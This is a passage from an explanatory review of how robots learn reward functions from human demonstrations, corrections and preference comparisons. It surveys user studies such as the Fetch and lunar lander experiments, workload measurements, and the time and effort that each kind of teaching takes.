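In simulation, these explanations helped little. With one neglected feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to trade that feature off against the others. The other weights also shrank as the weight on the named feature grew, because the total length of the weights was capped.

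Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people each used both the informed and the standard prior, with and without explanations. The researchers told participants to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. In each of the four conditions, participants watched three good trajectories and answered ten questions for each of two neglected features.

Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026), but did not significantly improve how well participants felt they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113).

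Simulated people may have gained less from explanations because they already weigh every feature correctly. Narrowing their attention mainly removes information. Real people can't watch everything at once, and ten questions may have been too few for the drawbacks of a narrow focus to appear.

At the end, participants ranked the four conditions from 1 (most preferred) to 4.

| Condition | Average rank |
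|---|---|
| Informed prior with explanations | 2.08 |
| Standard prior with explanations | 2.17 |
| Standard prior alone | 2.75 |
| Informed prior alone | 3.00 |

These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.231), so the study doesn't show that people preferred the conditions in which the robot learned more. Some participants liked having a cue about where to look. One preferred to balance the features, and another was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature.

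The robot had the correct list of underspecified features in every condition, so the study didn't test the sorting step. Participants also judged simulated movements against goals the researchers had set. The results are good evidence that correcting the starting belief helps when the robot already has the correct list.

### When a feature is missing

Flattening the belief can't help if the feature that matters isn't on the robot's list. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested DemPref in this situation. They simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on an arm's height above a table and its distances from a bowl and a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions. The researchers measured regret, the difference in reward between the best possible trajectory and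 the one the robot chose.

When the robot knew all three features, DemPref had lower regret than Mehta and Losey's method, which uses no list of features. When the researchers removed one feature, DemPref's regret grew as people gave more answers and ended significantly higher than the feature-free method's.

Mehta and Losey explain that the robot interpreted every answer in terms of the two features it could represent. Suppose a person picks a trajectory because it stays far from the ball, and that trajectory is also higher above the table. A robot that can't represent distance to the ball will infer that the person prefers higher trajectories. If height and distance from the ball tend to increase together in the trajectories it shows, each new answer will strengthen this inference. If they vary independently, the answers will look more like random errors, which do less lasting harm.

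The feature-free method trains three neural networks to score the robot's states. For each demonstration, a program generates slightly distorted copies, and the networks learn to score the original above the copies. Comparisons train the networks in the usual way. People can also push the arm during a movement to correct part of it, and the networks learn to score the corrected part above the original. The robot asks people to compare pairs of trajectories that the networks rank confidently but differently. In the 500-person simulation, questions chosen this way led to significantly lower regret than random ones.

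In another simulation, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee, giving each method six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly lower regret than six pieces of one kind or three each of two kinds. The three-way mix also performed about as well as a method that knew the relevant features (p = 0.548). Mehta and Losey then tested their method with 15 real participants, but they compared it with other methods that use no features, not with DemPref.

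The feature-free method still assumes that a demonstration is better than slightly different movements. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach across the table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal and the networks would learn to reward stopping short. That person could still recognise a complete movement in a comparison. The researchers suggest that future robots could identify which kinds of feedback are biased and rely on the others.

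### Letting the robot choose what to ask for

DemPref always collects demonstrations before comparisons. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the robot choose at each step whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a verdict of good or bad on one trajectory. It treats each kind of feedback as a choice that accepts some trajectories and rejects others. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each response, so the robot can calculate the information gain of every kind of question on the same scale.

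The robot can also take the person's effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned example effort values of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a verdict, and divided each question's information gain by the logarithm of its effort value. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration needs only 1.3 times the information gain of a comparison to be the better choice, even though its effort value is twice as high.

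When the researchers ignored costs, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in all three tasks that allowed demonstrations, although in Lunar Lander it occasionally went back for another demonstration. DemPref uses the same order, but here no one imposed it. In a fourth task, which didn't allow demonstrations, the robot asked for 14 to 18 corrections before it switched to comparisons. When the researchers included costs, it asked for more of the low-cost verdicts.

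INQUIRE had the best average performance across the tasks. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where repeated demonstrations tend to be nearly identical. But the version of DemPref in this test used three demonstrations and then selected comparison questions by volume removal, while INQUIRE selected its questions by information gain. Some of INQUIRE's advantage over DemPref may therefore come from better comparison questions rather than from choosing which kind of feedback to request.

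The teachers were simulated, and the robot assumed a β of 20 for every kind of feedback. This favours demonstrations, which real people usually find harder to get right. In the three-trajectory example, the best comparison carries more information than a demonstration even when β is 5 for both, so a robot that followed INQUIRE's rule there would start with the comparison. Bıyık and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this choice, because it covers demonstrations that the person gives unprompted. They acknowledge that when a robot can request several kinds of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative each kind is and how much effort it takes.

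*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses a similar rule as a baseline, weighing the information from a preference question, or the skill gained from a demonstration, against the effort it takes. Using such a rule with real people requires measuring how much effort each kind of teaching takes and how reliable it is. The effort values in INQUIRE were only examples, and a robot that underestimates the effort of a demonstration will ask for too many demonstrations.

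## User studies of which method people prefer

In the best-known user study, people taught a Fetch arm once with demonstrations alone and once with a single demonstration followed by comparisons. Most preferred the combination, but nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone. People ranked demonstrating above comparing in a study with a simulated lunar lander, which is the closest to a direct test of the two methods. Both results can be right because the Fetch participants gave their opinions after watching what the robot had learned, while the lander participants judged only the experience of teaching.

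### The 2019 Fetch study

Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people, six of whom had some experience in robotics. The participants taught a real Fetch arm to get its gripper as close as possible to a goal while keeping it low and away from a box. The researchers set these aims, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted from the robot.

Each participant used both systems, and the researchers varied which came first. With Bayesian IRL, participants practised and then gave five demonstrations by steering the gripper with a keyboard. With DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison queries.

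The researchers chose these amounts because both systems estimated the true reward weights about equally well when tested with a simulated person. But the simulated person had no trouble steering. Five demonstrations from someone struggling with a keyboard are probably less informative, so the amounts may not have been equivalent for real people.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot in simulation, once with each learned reward function. Participants watched the real arm perform three movements for each system, in a different scene from the one they had taught it in. The researchers used two such test scenes. They lowered the table during these movements so that the arm couldn't hit it, and told participants they had.

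After watching each system's movements, participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale:

- The robot accomplished the task well.
- The robot did what they wanted.
- It was easy to train the robot with this system.
- They would want to use this system again.

They also chose which robot had done the task better and which system they would prefer for training a robot on a similar task.

Participants favoured DemPref on both choices, and both preferences were statistically significant (p = 0.0201 for each). They did not rate it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although it required one demonstration instead of five.

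Participants' comments suggest why. Several people complained about the keyboard, and one wrote that IRL was difficult for someone who wasn't "kinetically gifted". But several also complained about DemPref's queries, which took about 45 seconds each to generate, or about 11 minutes of waiting over 15 queries. Another participant found the queries tricky to interpret and wanted the robot to point out, for example, which trajectory avoided the box better.

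### How many people preferred the mixture

Palan and colleagues don't report in the text or appendix how many people chose each system, but we can make an inference from the p-value. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for how strongly each person favours one system. If participants only had to pick one system, every answer has the same strength, and the test amounts to counting votes. The table shows the p-values that different splits of 15 votes would produce.

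| Votes for DemPref and IRL | Normal approximation | Exact sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 4 | 0.071 | 0.118 |
| 12 to 3 | 0.0201 | 0.035 |
| 13 to 2 | 0.0045 | 0.007 |

The reported value of 0.0201 matches a split of 12 to 3 under the normal approximation. No other split gives this value, even if the test left out participants who had no preference. But if people answered on a graded scale, other patterns could produce it, so the split is an inference.

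The normal approximation somewhat overstates the strength of the result. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.035, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants chose DemPref over IRL by 12 to 3, and if one of the 12 had chosen IRL instead, neither calculation would have given a p-value below 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would choose DemPref runs from about 52% to 96%, so the study supports a majority for DemPref but can't show whether it is narrow or overwhelming.

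A sample of 15 also makes it easy to miss a real difference. If 70% of people would choose one system over another, at least 12 of the 15 participants would choose it in only 30% of studies this size. A rating scale may detect smaller differences than a vote, but the result for ease doesn't show that the two systems were equally easy.

### Why the robots trained only on demonstrations did badly

Palan and colleagues expected DemPref to do better than IRL, but they were surprised by how badly IRL did. In many cases, the arm didn't reach for the goal at all. IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one of the test scenes, the box was closer to the robot than it had been during training, so reaching for the goal would have lost more reward than it gained.

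This can easily happen with the weights the researchers gave their simulated person for this task: −0.6 for distance to the goal, −0.3 for height and 0.9 for distance to the box. Suppose the features are plain distances in metres, and reaching for the goal doesn't change the arm's average height. The other distances here are invented.

| If the arm reaches instead of staying back | Box further away | Box closer |
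|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average distance to goal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reduction in average distance to box | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Change in reward | +0.06 | −0.03 |

The arm reaches for the goal when the box is further away but stays back when it is closer, although the weights are the same. A person who only wants to avoid a collision may not care about an extra 10 centimetres of clearance, but a linear reward keeps increasing with distance. The problem may therefore be partly in the features.

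Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training scenes would have helped IRL. They report that these problems affected DemPref much less, and they suggest that learning from preferences may be more robust to poor features, but they did not test that explanation separately.

Another possible cause is the omission of the normalising sum, which shifts the robot's belief towards the demonstrated feature values. A demonstration that averages 0.40 metres from the goal and 0.35 metres from the box would give both distances positive weights, so the robot would learn to stay away from the goal as well as the box. DemPref could correct this mistake with its 15 answers, but IRL had only the demonstrations.

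This may not have happened. A demonstration helped the robot learn the Fetch task in simulation, which would be unlikely if the features were raw distances. But it remains possible, so the failure of the IRL robots is not clear evidence about the quality of people's demonstrations.

### What the participants were choosing between

DemPref replaced four demonstrations with 15 comparisons and produced a robot that participants thought performed better. Participants who chose it for future use may have liked answering queries, wanted to avoid the keyboard, or preferred whichever system had produced the better robot, but the study doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

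Participants' answers to the two choice questions were probably related. If the split was 12 to 3 both times, at least nine of the 15 people thought DemPref's robot did better and also preferred to use DemPref in future. The question about ease measured the experience of teaching more directly, and its results did not differ significantly between the methods. But participants also answered that question after seeing the robot perform, so a bad result may have affected how easy the training seemed.

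A different way of demonstrating might have changed people's preferences. In *How to Train Your Robots* (2025), 12 university students demonstrated tasks by guiding a robot arm by hand and by controlling it remotely, with either virtual-reality equipment or a spacemouse (a desktop controller for 3D movement). They needed less practice to feel confident with hand guidance (p = 0.038). They also preferred hand guidance for controlling the robot, but remote control for collecting large amounts of data. None of the students used a keyboard or answered comparison queries, so the study doesn't show whether hand guidance would have reversed the Fetch result.

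Bıyık and colleagues describe the Fetch study again in their journal article, as does Bıyık in 2022. The sample and the participants' comments are the same, so these accounts are not independent confirmations of the result.

### Adding corrections to the mixture

Mehta and Losey also had people compare ways of teaching a real arm, but their 15 participants guided it by hand instead of using a keyboard. Five people taught a seven-jointed Franka arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to reach a goal while staying away from the person teaching it, and five taught it to scoop with a cup and then pour. Each person taught their task with four learning methods, starting afresh with each one, and the order of the methods varied between people.

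Every method received six interactions:

| Method | What people gave it |
|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |
| Behaviour cloning, which imitates people without learning a reward | 6 demonstrations |
| Adversarial IRL, which learns a neural-network reward | 6 demonstrations |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |

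People using behaviour cloning or adversarial IRL could correct part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating the whole task again. They kept giving full demonstrations because the robot's behaviour was still so far from what they wanted after the first two.

Participants then rated each method on seven-point scales. Each scale combined two statements, one favourable and one unfavourable. The table gives the p-values for comparing Mehta and Losey's method with each of the others.

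| Scale | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial IRL | Atari method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback was easy to give | 0.486 | 0.700 | 0.185 |
| The robot learned the task | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |
| They liked using different types of feedback | 0.689 | 0.571 | 0.427 |
| They would use the method in future | 0.353 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |

People thought the robot learned better with the three-way mixture than with any other method. They preferred to use it over adversarial IRL and the Atari method, but not significantly over behaviour cloning, which used only demonstrations. Ratings of ease did not differ significantly, as in the Fetch study. The ratings don't clearly show that people enjoyed giving several kinds of feedback for its own sake.

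People may have preferred the three-way mixture and behaviour cloning partly because they were quicker, as Mehta and Losey acknowledge. With these methods, it took about 10 minutes from the start of teaching until the robot completed the task by itself. With the other two, it took more than 15 minutes on average because the robot needed longer to train.

The robot's performance is another possible explanation. Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) than adversarial IRL and the Atari method on all three tasks, but it beat behaviour cloning significantly only on the task of staying away from the person. The study had only five people per task, so it could easily have missed differences on the other two.

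The Atari method's poor ratings show that people don't always like methods that combine demonstrations and comparisons. The Atari method trains a neural network through reinforcement learning, and six interactions gave it little data. The poor ratings don't necessarily apply to DemPref, which has far less to learn because it uses a short list of features.

Nobody in this study taught the robot with comparisons alone, although Mehta and Losey tested that condition on simulated people. With their learning method, six corrections led to lower average regret than six demonstrations, six comparisons, or three of each. Corrections may therefore account for some of the three-way mixture's success with real people, since the other methods received no corrections.

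### Demonstrating and comparing as separate tasks

No published study seems to have asked people which method they preferred after teaching a robot with demonstrations alone, with comparisons alone and with a mixture of the two. The 2021 survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* noted that there had been little discussion of how different kinds of teaching compare.

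Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared demonstrations and comparisons as separate tasks. They analysed the answers of 144 people recruited online, half of whom worked on a simulated lunar lander and half on captions for photographs. Each person tried four kinds of teaching, five times each, and the researchers used every possible order of the four equally often.

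In the lander task, the goal was to land upright between two flags. People demonstrated this by flying the lander with a keyboard, using four possible actions. For comparisons, they watched two videos and chose the better flight. They also gave single flights a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used a slider to mark the best part of a flight. The researchers had prepared equal numbers of successful and failed flights for these videos.

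For the photographs, participants demonstrated by typing a one-word caption and compared by choosing the better of two captions. At the end, they all ranked the four kinds of teaching. The researchers combined the rankings with a Condorcet method, which puts one option above another if more people ranked it higher.

| Rank | Lunar lander | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrate | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
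| 2 | Compare | Compare |
| 3 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Demonstrate |
| 4 | Mark the best part | Mark the best part |

People therefore preferred giving demonstrations in the lander task and making comparisons in the caption task. The researchers don't report how close these votes were, so the ranking alone doesn't show how strong either preference was.

Demonstrations also did better on other measures in the lander task. People took longer to answer a comparison than to fly the lander, and they were less confident in their answers (p < 0.01 for each). Koppol and colleagues report no significant difference between the two methods in mental effort, frustration, complexity or ease of use.

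The researchers had expected teaching to become harder as the number of possible responses grew, which would make demonstrations the hardest method. They suggest that people take mental shortcuts, since someone flying a lander doesn't consider every possible sequence of actions. People also had to watch two flights before they could answer a comparison, and choosing between two failures may have been hard. Flying the lander may also have been more fun, but the study didn't ask about enjoyment.

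In the caption task, people felt more confident typing their own caption than choosing between two, yet they preferred choosing. A robot designer therefore can't assume that people will prefer the method that makes them most confident in their answers.

The lander result may not carry over to a robot arm. Four keys are enough to fly a simulated lander, whereas the Fetch participants had to steer a gripper past a real box. The lander participants also never saw a robot learn from their teaching, so good or bad results couldn't influence their rankings. But this also means the rankings don't show which system people would choose if one of them learned much better.

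The study used equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, but a robot might need more of one than the other. In the Fetch study, 15 comparisons replaced four demonstrations. If the lander study had used that ratio, people might have found comparing even less attractive.

### When the robot learns better but people don't notice

People also may not teach best with the method they prefer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports a study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a grid world. The researchers then inferred the rewards from demonstrations alone, from comparisons alone and from a selection of both that the learning algorithm chose.

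This study comes close to the missing three-way comparison, but it measured how well the algorithm learned, not which method people liked. The participants' comparisons were nearly perfect, while their demonstrations had more errors. Learning from demonstrations improved when the researchers estimated the rationality coefficient β from each person's feedback on the other four reward functions instead of setting it to 1. The improvement was particularly large when the algorithm chose between the two kinds of feedback.

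The study shows that a hybrid system can perform worse if it uses the wrong β for demonstrations. Someone who dislikes such a system may be reacting to that β value rather than to the mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. The study doesn't show that demonstrations are generally less accurate, because the researchers made demonstrating harder by using slippery controls.

Other studies don't show which of the two methods people prefer. *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) studied people who could combine demonstrations with evaluations of the robot's behaviour, but not with comparisons. Merker and colleagues used both methods, but with separate groups of 12 people, so no participant could say which they preferred.

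In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) had people teach a real robot a movement with either comparisons or star ratings. The robot learned faster from comparisons, but people's ratings of the experience did not differ significantly. A follow-up study attributed the faster learning to how well people gave each kind of feedback, rather than to the different learning algorithms used for each.

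Hindemith and colleagues found that a better-performing method doesn't always get better ratings, and the comparison with behaviour cloning in Mehta and Losey's study suggests the same. The contrast in the Fetch study was unusually easy to see, because under one system the arm often didn't reach for the goal at all.

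## Time, effort and ease of each kind of teaching

Answering comparison queries spares people nearly all the physical work of demonstrating, but it doesn't always save time, and there is little evidence that it takes less mental effort. The number of queries is a poor measure of the time and effort a person spends teaching. At the speeds researchers have measured, 15 queries could take one minute or 22 minutes, depending mainly on how long the movements last and how long the robot takes to compute each query.

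### What goes into one answer or one demonstration

To answer a query, a person has to watch two movements and compare them. If a real arm performs them one after the other, answering takes at least as long as the two movements combined. In Merker and colleagues' study of hand-guided demonstrations, an unguided demonstration lasted 17 seconds on average, so watching two movements of that length would take twice as long as demonstrating one. A simulator can shorten this by playing both at once. The person may also have to wait while the robot looks for a good pair.

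A demonstration takes more time and effort than the length of its recording suggests. People have to learn the controls, some attempts fail, and someone has to reset the scene. Merker and colleagues' participants gave three practice demonstrations in each condition before the six that counted.

In *How to Train Your Robots*, guiding the arm by hand also added a replay step. The recording contained the arm's positions but not the commands that would produce them, so the researchers reset the scene and had the arm repeat each movement. Replaying took twice as long for tasks that needed a firm push, such as pressing the top of a sanitiser bottle. A robot that learns reward weights from features such as distance to a box could skip this step, because the recorded path already contains those distances.

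The controls also make a large difference. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a Franka arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each person demonstrated by guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The researchers then replayed the recordings on the arm to see whether it completed the task. The table gives the average length of a demonstration and the share of successful replays.

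| Way of demonstrating | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 17.4 s, 88% | 19.5 s, 83% | 24.0 s, 58% |
| Joystick | 26.1 s, 99% | 39.2 s, 80% | 65.3 s, 53% |
| Gestures | 38.2 s, 93% | 41.6 s, 72% | 74.8 s, 49% |

Hand guidance was fastest on every task, although the joystick was more reliable for the peg. Failed recordings add to the time needed. If the success rate is the chance that a recording is usable, and the person starts again after each failure, a usable cable demonstration takes about 41 seconds by hand and 123 by joystick. The difference is smaller for the peg, at 20 seconds by hand and 26 by joystick.

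### Physical and mental effort

Time doesn't show how tiring a method is, so many researchers also use the NASA-TLX questionnaire. People rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six ratings, with the last one reversed so that a higher score means more workload.

The average can hide a large difference on a single scale. If one method scores 30 points higher than another on physical demand and the same on everything else, its overall score is only five points higher. Two methods can also have the same overall score even though one tires the arms and the other takes more concentration.

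Vanc and colleagues found that the joystick took less physical effort than hand guidance but more mental effort. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the joystick's physical demand at 1.6, the lowest of the three methods. They rated its mental demand at 3.9, compared with 1.7 for hand guidance, and found the joystick more frustrating. Some said they had to think about which button to press. Everyone named hand guidance as the easiest method, but only five wanted to use it in future, and two preferred gestures. The averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of the eight participants filled in the questionnaire.

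*DexDirect* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system in which people guide the arm by hand. Its overall workload score was 2.01, compared with 3.08 for TeleDex and 3.81 for AnyTeleop, which are both teleoperation systems. Its mental demand score was 1.77, compared with 3.19 for TeleDex. People using teleoperation have to work out how their movements correspond to the robot's and correct errors by eye. Hand guidance removes most of that work but requires people to push the arm.

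Whether comparisons are easier than demonstrations depends on how people control the robot when demonstrating. Comparisons can save the most physical effort when people would otherwise guide the robot by hand. A joystick takes little physical effort, so any large saving over it would have to be in mental effort.

### Comparisons against hand guidance

Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for answering queries and for giving demonstrations by guiding an arm by hand. The query ratings came from the 12 people in their study of informed priors and explanations, and the demonstration ratings came from the 12 people in their earlier study. Both sets of ratings cover cases where the robot had named the feature it was unsure about.

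| NASA-TLX score | Comparison queries | Hand-guided demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, leaving out physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload. The rest could easily be chance, since the reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points in favour of demonstrations to 15 points in favour of comparisons. But the study is too small to show that the two methods are equally demanding in other ways.

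The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The demonstration group was older on average (28.5 years versus 23.8). The groups also did different amounts of work before rating their workload, with one group giving nine demonstrations, including practice, and the other making 20 comparisons.

The people who answered queries watched pairs of simulated movements side by side, replayed them as often as they liked, and clicked a button to answer, without ever standing next to a moving robot. Merker and colleagues used a simulator because letting a real arm perform arbitrary movements without a filter is unsafe, and with a filter people would see only acceptable movements. The physical demand score of 3.8 therefore applies to using a computer. Comparing movements on a real arm could take longer and feel more stressful.

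Explanations made answering queries much less demanding. The average workload score was 17.2 or 17.6 when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, and 24.7 or 25.1 when it didn't (p = 0.002 for the effect of explanations). Unexplained comparisons were about as demanding overall as explained demonstrations. If the physical demand stayed near 3.8, the other five ratings must have averaged about 29, compared with 22.7 for the explained demonstrations.

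That comparison is unfair to queries, because only the demonstrators had guidance. In the earlier study, unguided demonstrations scored 28.1, slightly more than unexplained comparisons. The explanation may affect mental effort at least as much as the choice between demonstrating and comparing does.

### When people can't demonstrate

Vanc and colleagues point out that hand guidance requires safe access to the robot and enough strength and control to move it. Some people with paralysis can't guide a robot arm, and some can't use a joystick either. For them, comparisons are best evaluated against other methods that need no movement.

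Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested three such methods with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to learn how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how often it should give notifications, and how far away it should stay. Each person used all three methods, and the researchers varied the order.

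| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire: pick a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Comments: say or type what they thought of the robot's behaviour | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons: judge every pair of configurations | Stopped after 30 min, with about 41 of 153 done |

A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot, such as keeping a greater distance when it approaches from one side. Participants rated giving comments as less demanding than making comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales, and as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. They rated effort and frustration slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire, but the researchers attribute this to one participant who was exhausted after doing the comparisons first.

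At about 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours, which few people would accept, with or without a disability. But the researchers asked about every possible pair of the 18 options, and a robot that chose its questions would need far fewer. Ranking the options consistently takes at least 53 well-chosen comparisons. If a linear reward with three features were enough, the rough estimate from earlier is 24 answers at 80% accuracy, or about 18 minutes at this pace.

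Shankar and colleagues asked about every pair because a person's preference for one setting can depend on another. Someone might prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it could startle them. A linear reward with one weight per setting can't represent this, so 24 answers might not be enough. The researchers argue that even actively chosen comparisons would be too demanding for these users, but they did not test any.

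Session length also affects the workload ratings. People rated comparisons after half an hour and the other methods after four to six minutes, so the ratings don't show whether a single comparison is more tiring than a single comment. The researchers also didn't compare the robot behaviour that each method produced, because nobody finished the comparisons. The study gives good evidence against exhaustive comparison, but little about a short session of well-chosen queries.

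Comparisons may suit some people who can't use the other methods, because answering one only requires signaling one of two options, for instance by looking left or right. Everyone in this study could speak or type, but Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that people with more severe impairments may rely on limited or unreliable communication aids.

### Timing both methods in the same people

The 2025 and 2026 studies described above each timed only demonstrations or only comparisons. Koppol and colleagues timed both in the same people. In their lunar lander task, choosing between two flights took longer than flying the lander.

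Participants also rated their mental effort after each kind of teaching. As a second measure of effort, they had to press a key while teaching whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the teaching took up more of their attention.

In the lander task, people reacted more slowly while flying the lander to demonstrate than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (p < 0.05). But they rated comparing as significantly more mentally demanding than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Neither reaction time nor rated mental effort differed significantly between demonstrating and comparing.

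Ratings and reaction times conflicted more sharply in the photo task. People rated marking the relevant part of a picture as the hardest kind of teaching, yet they reacted to the circle fastest during it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people took longer on this task and so had more chances to respond to the circle. A single measure of mental effort is therefore weak evidence that one kind of teaching is easier than another.

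### What 30 minutes buys

The rough time estimate below combines the measured times. The demonstration times come from Vanc and colleagues' probe task, and the slow comparison time comes from the paralysis study. The fast comparison time is four seconds, close to the pace at which people judged short clips of a simulated backflip for Christiano and colleagues. The computing times are the 6.3 seconds that information gain took with 32 features in Dennler and colleagues' simulations and the 45 seconds that Palan and colleagues' participants waited.

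| What the person does | Seconds each | Number in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by hand | 19.5 | 92 |
| Demonstration by hand, with one replay | 39.0 | 46 |
| Demonstration by joystick | 39.2 | 45 |
| Fast comparison, no wait | 4.0 | 450 |
| Fast comparison, 6.3-second wait | 10.3 | 174 |
| Fast comparison, 45-second wait | 49.0 | 36 |
| Slow comparison, no wait | 43.9 | 41 |
| Slow comparison, 45-second wait | 88.9 | 20 |

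Computing time matters most when people answer quickly. A 45-second wait cuts the number of fast comparisons by 92% but only halves the number of slow ones. The demonstration figures leave out practice, failures and resetting the scene. If each reset took 20 seconds, the number of demonstrations by hand would fall from 92 to 45.

These counts don't show how much the robot learns. In Palan and colleagues' Fetch study, 15 comparisons replaced four demonstrations, which gives a rough conversion rate. At that rate, comparisons save time only if each one, including the wait, takes less than 4/15 as long as a demonstration. The limit is about 5 seconds if people demonstrate by guiding the robot by hand and 10 seconds if they use a joystick, so a 45-second wait alone would exceed both.

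This exchange rate probably favours demonstrations, because it comes from a simulated person. If a real person's joystick demonstrations were only a quarter as informative, the limit would rise to about 42 seconds, and without a wait even the slow comparisons would give nearly as much information per minute as demonstrations. The rate also can't hold for a full half-hour of demonstrations, because 92 of them in the same scene would mostly repeat the same information.

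The wait is probably the easiest burden to reduce. While the person watches one pair, the robot could prepare the next question for each of the two possible answers. If it can run both computations at once, a 45-second computation would be almost finished by the end of a slow, 44-second comparison. If the person answers in four seconds, this would save only four seconds per question, so the robot would need a faster way to choose questions, such as scoring pairs of trajectories it had generated in advance.
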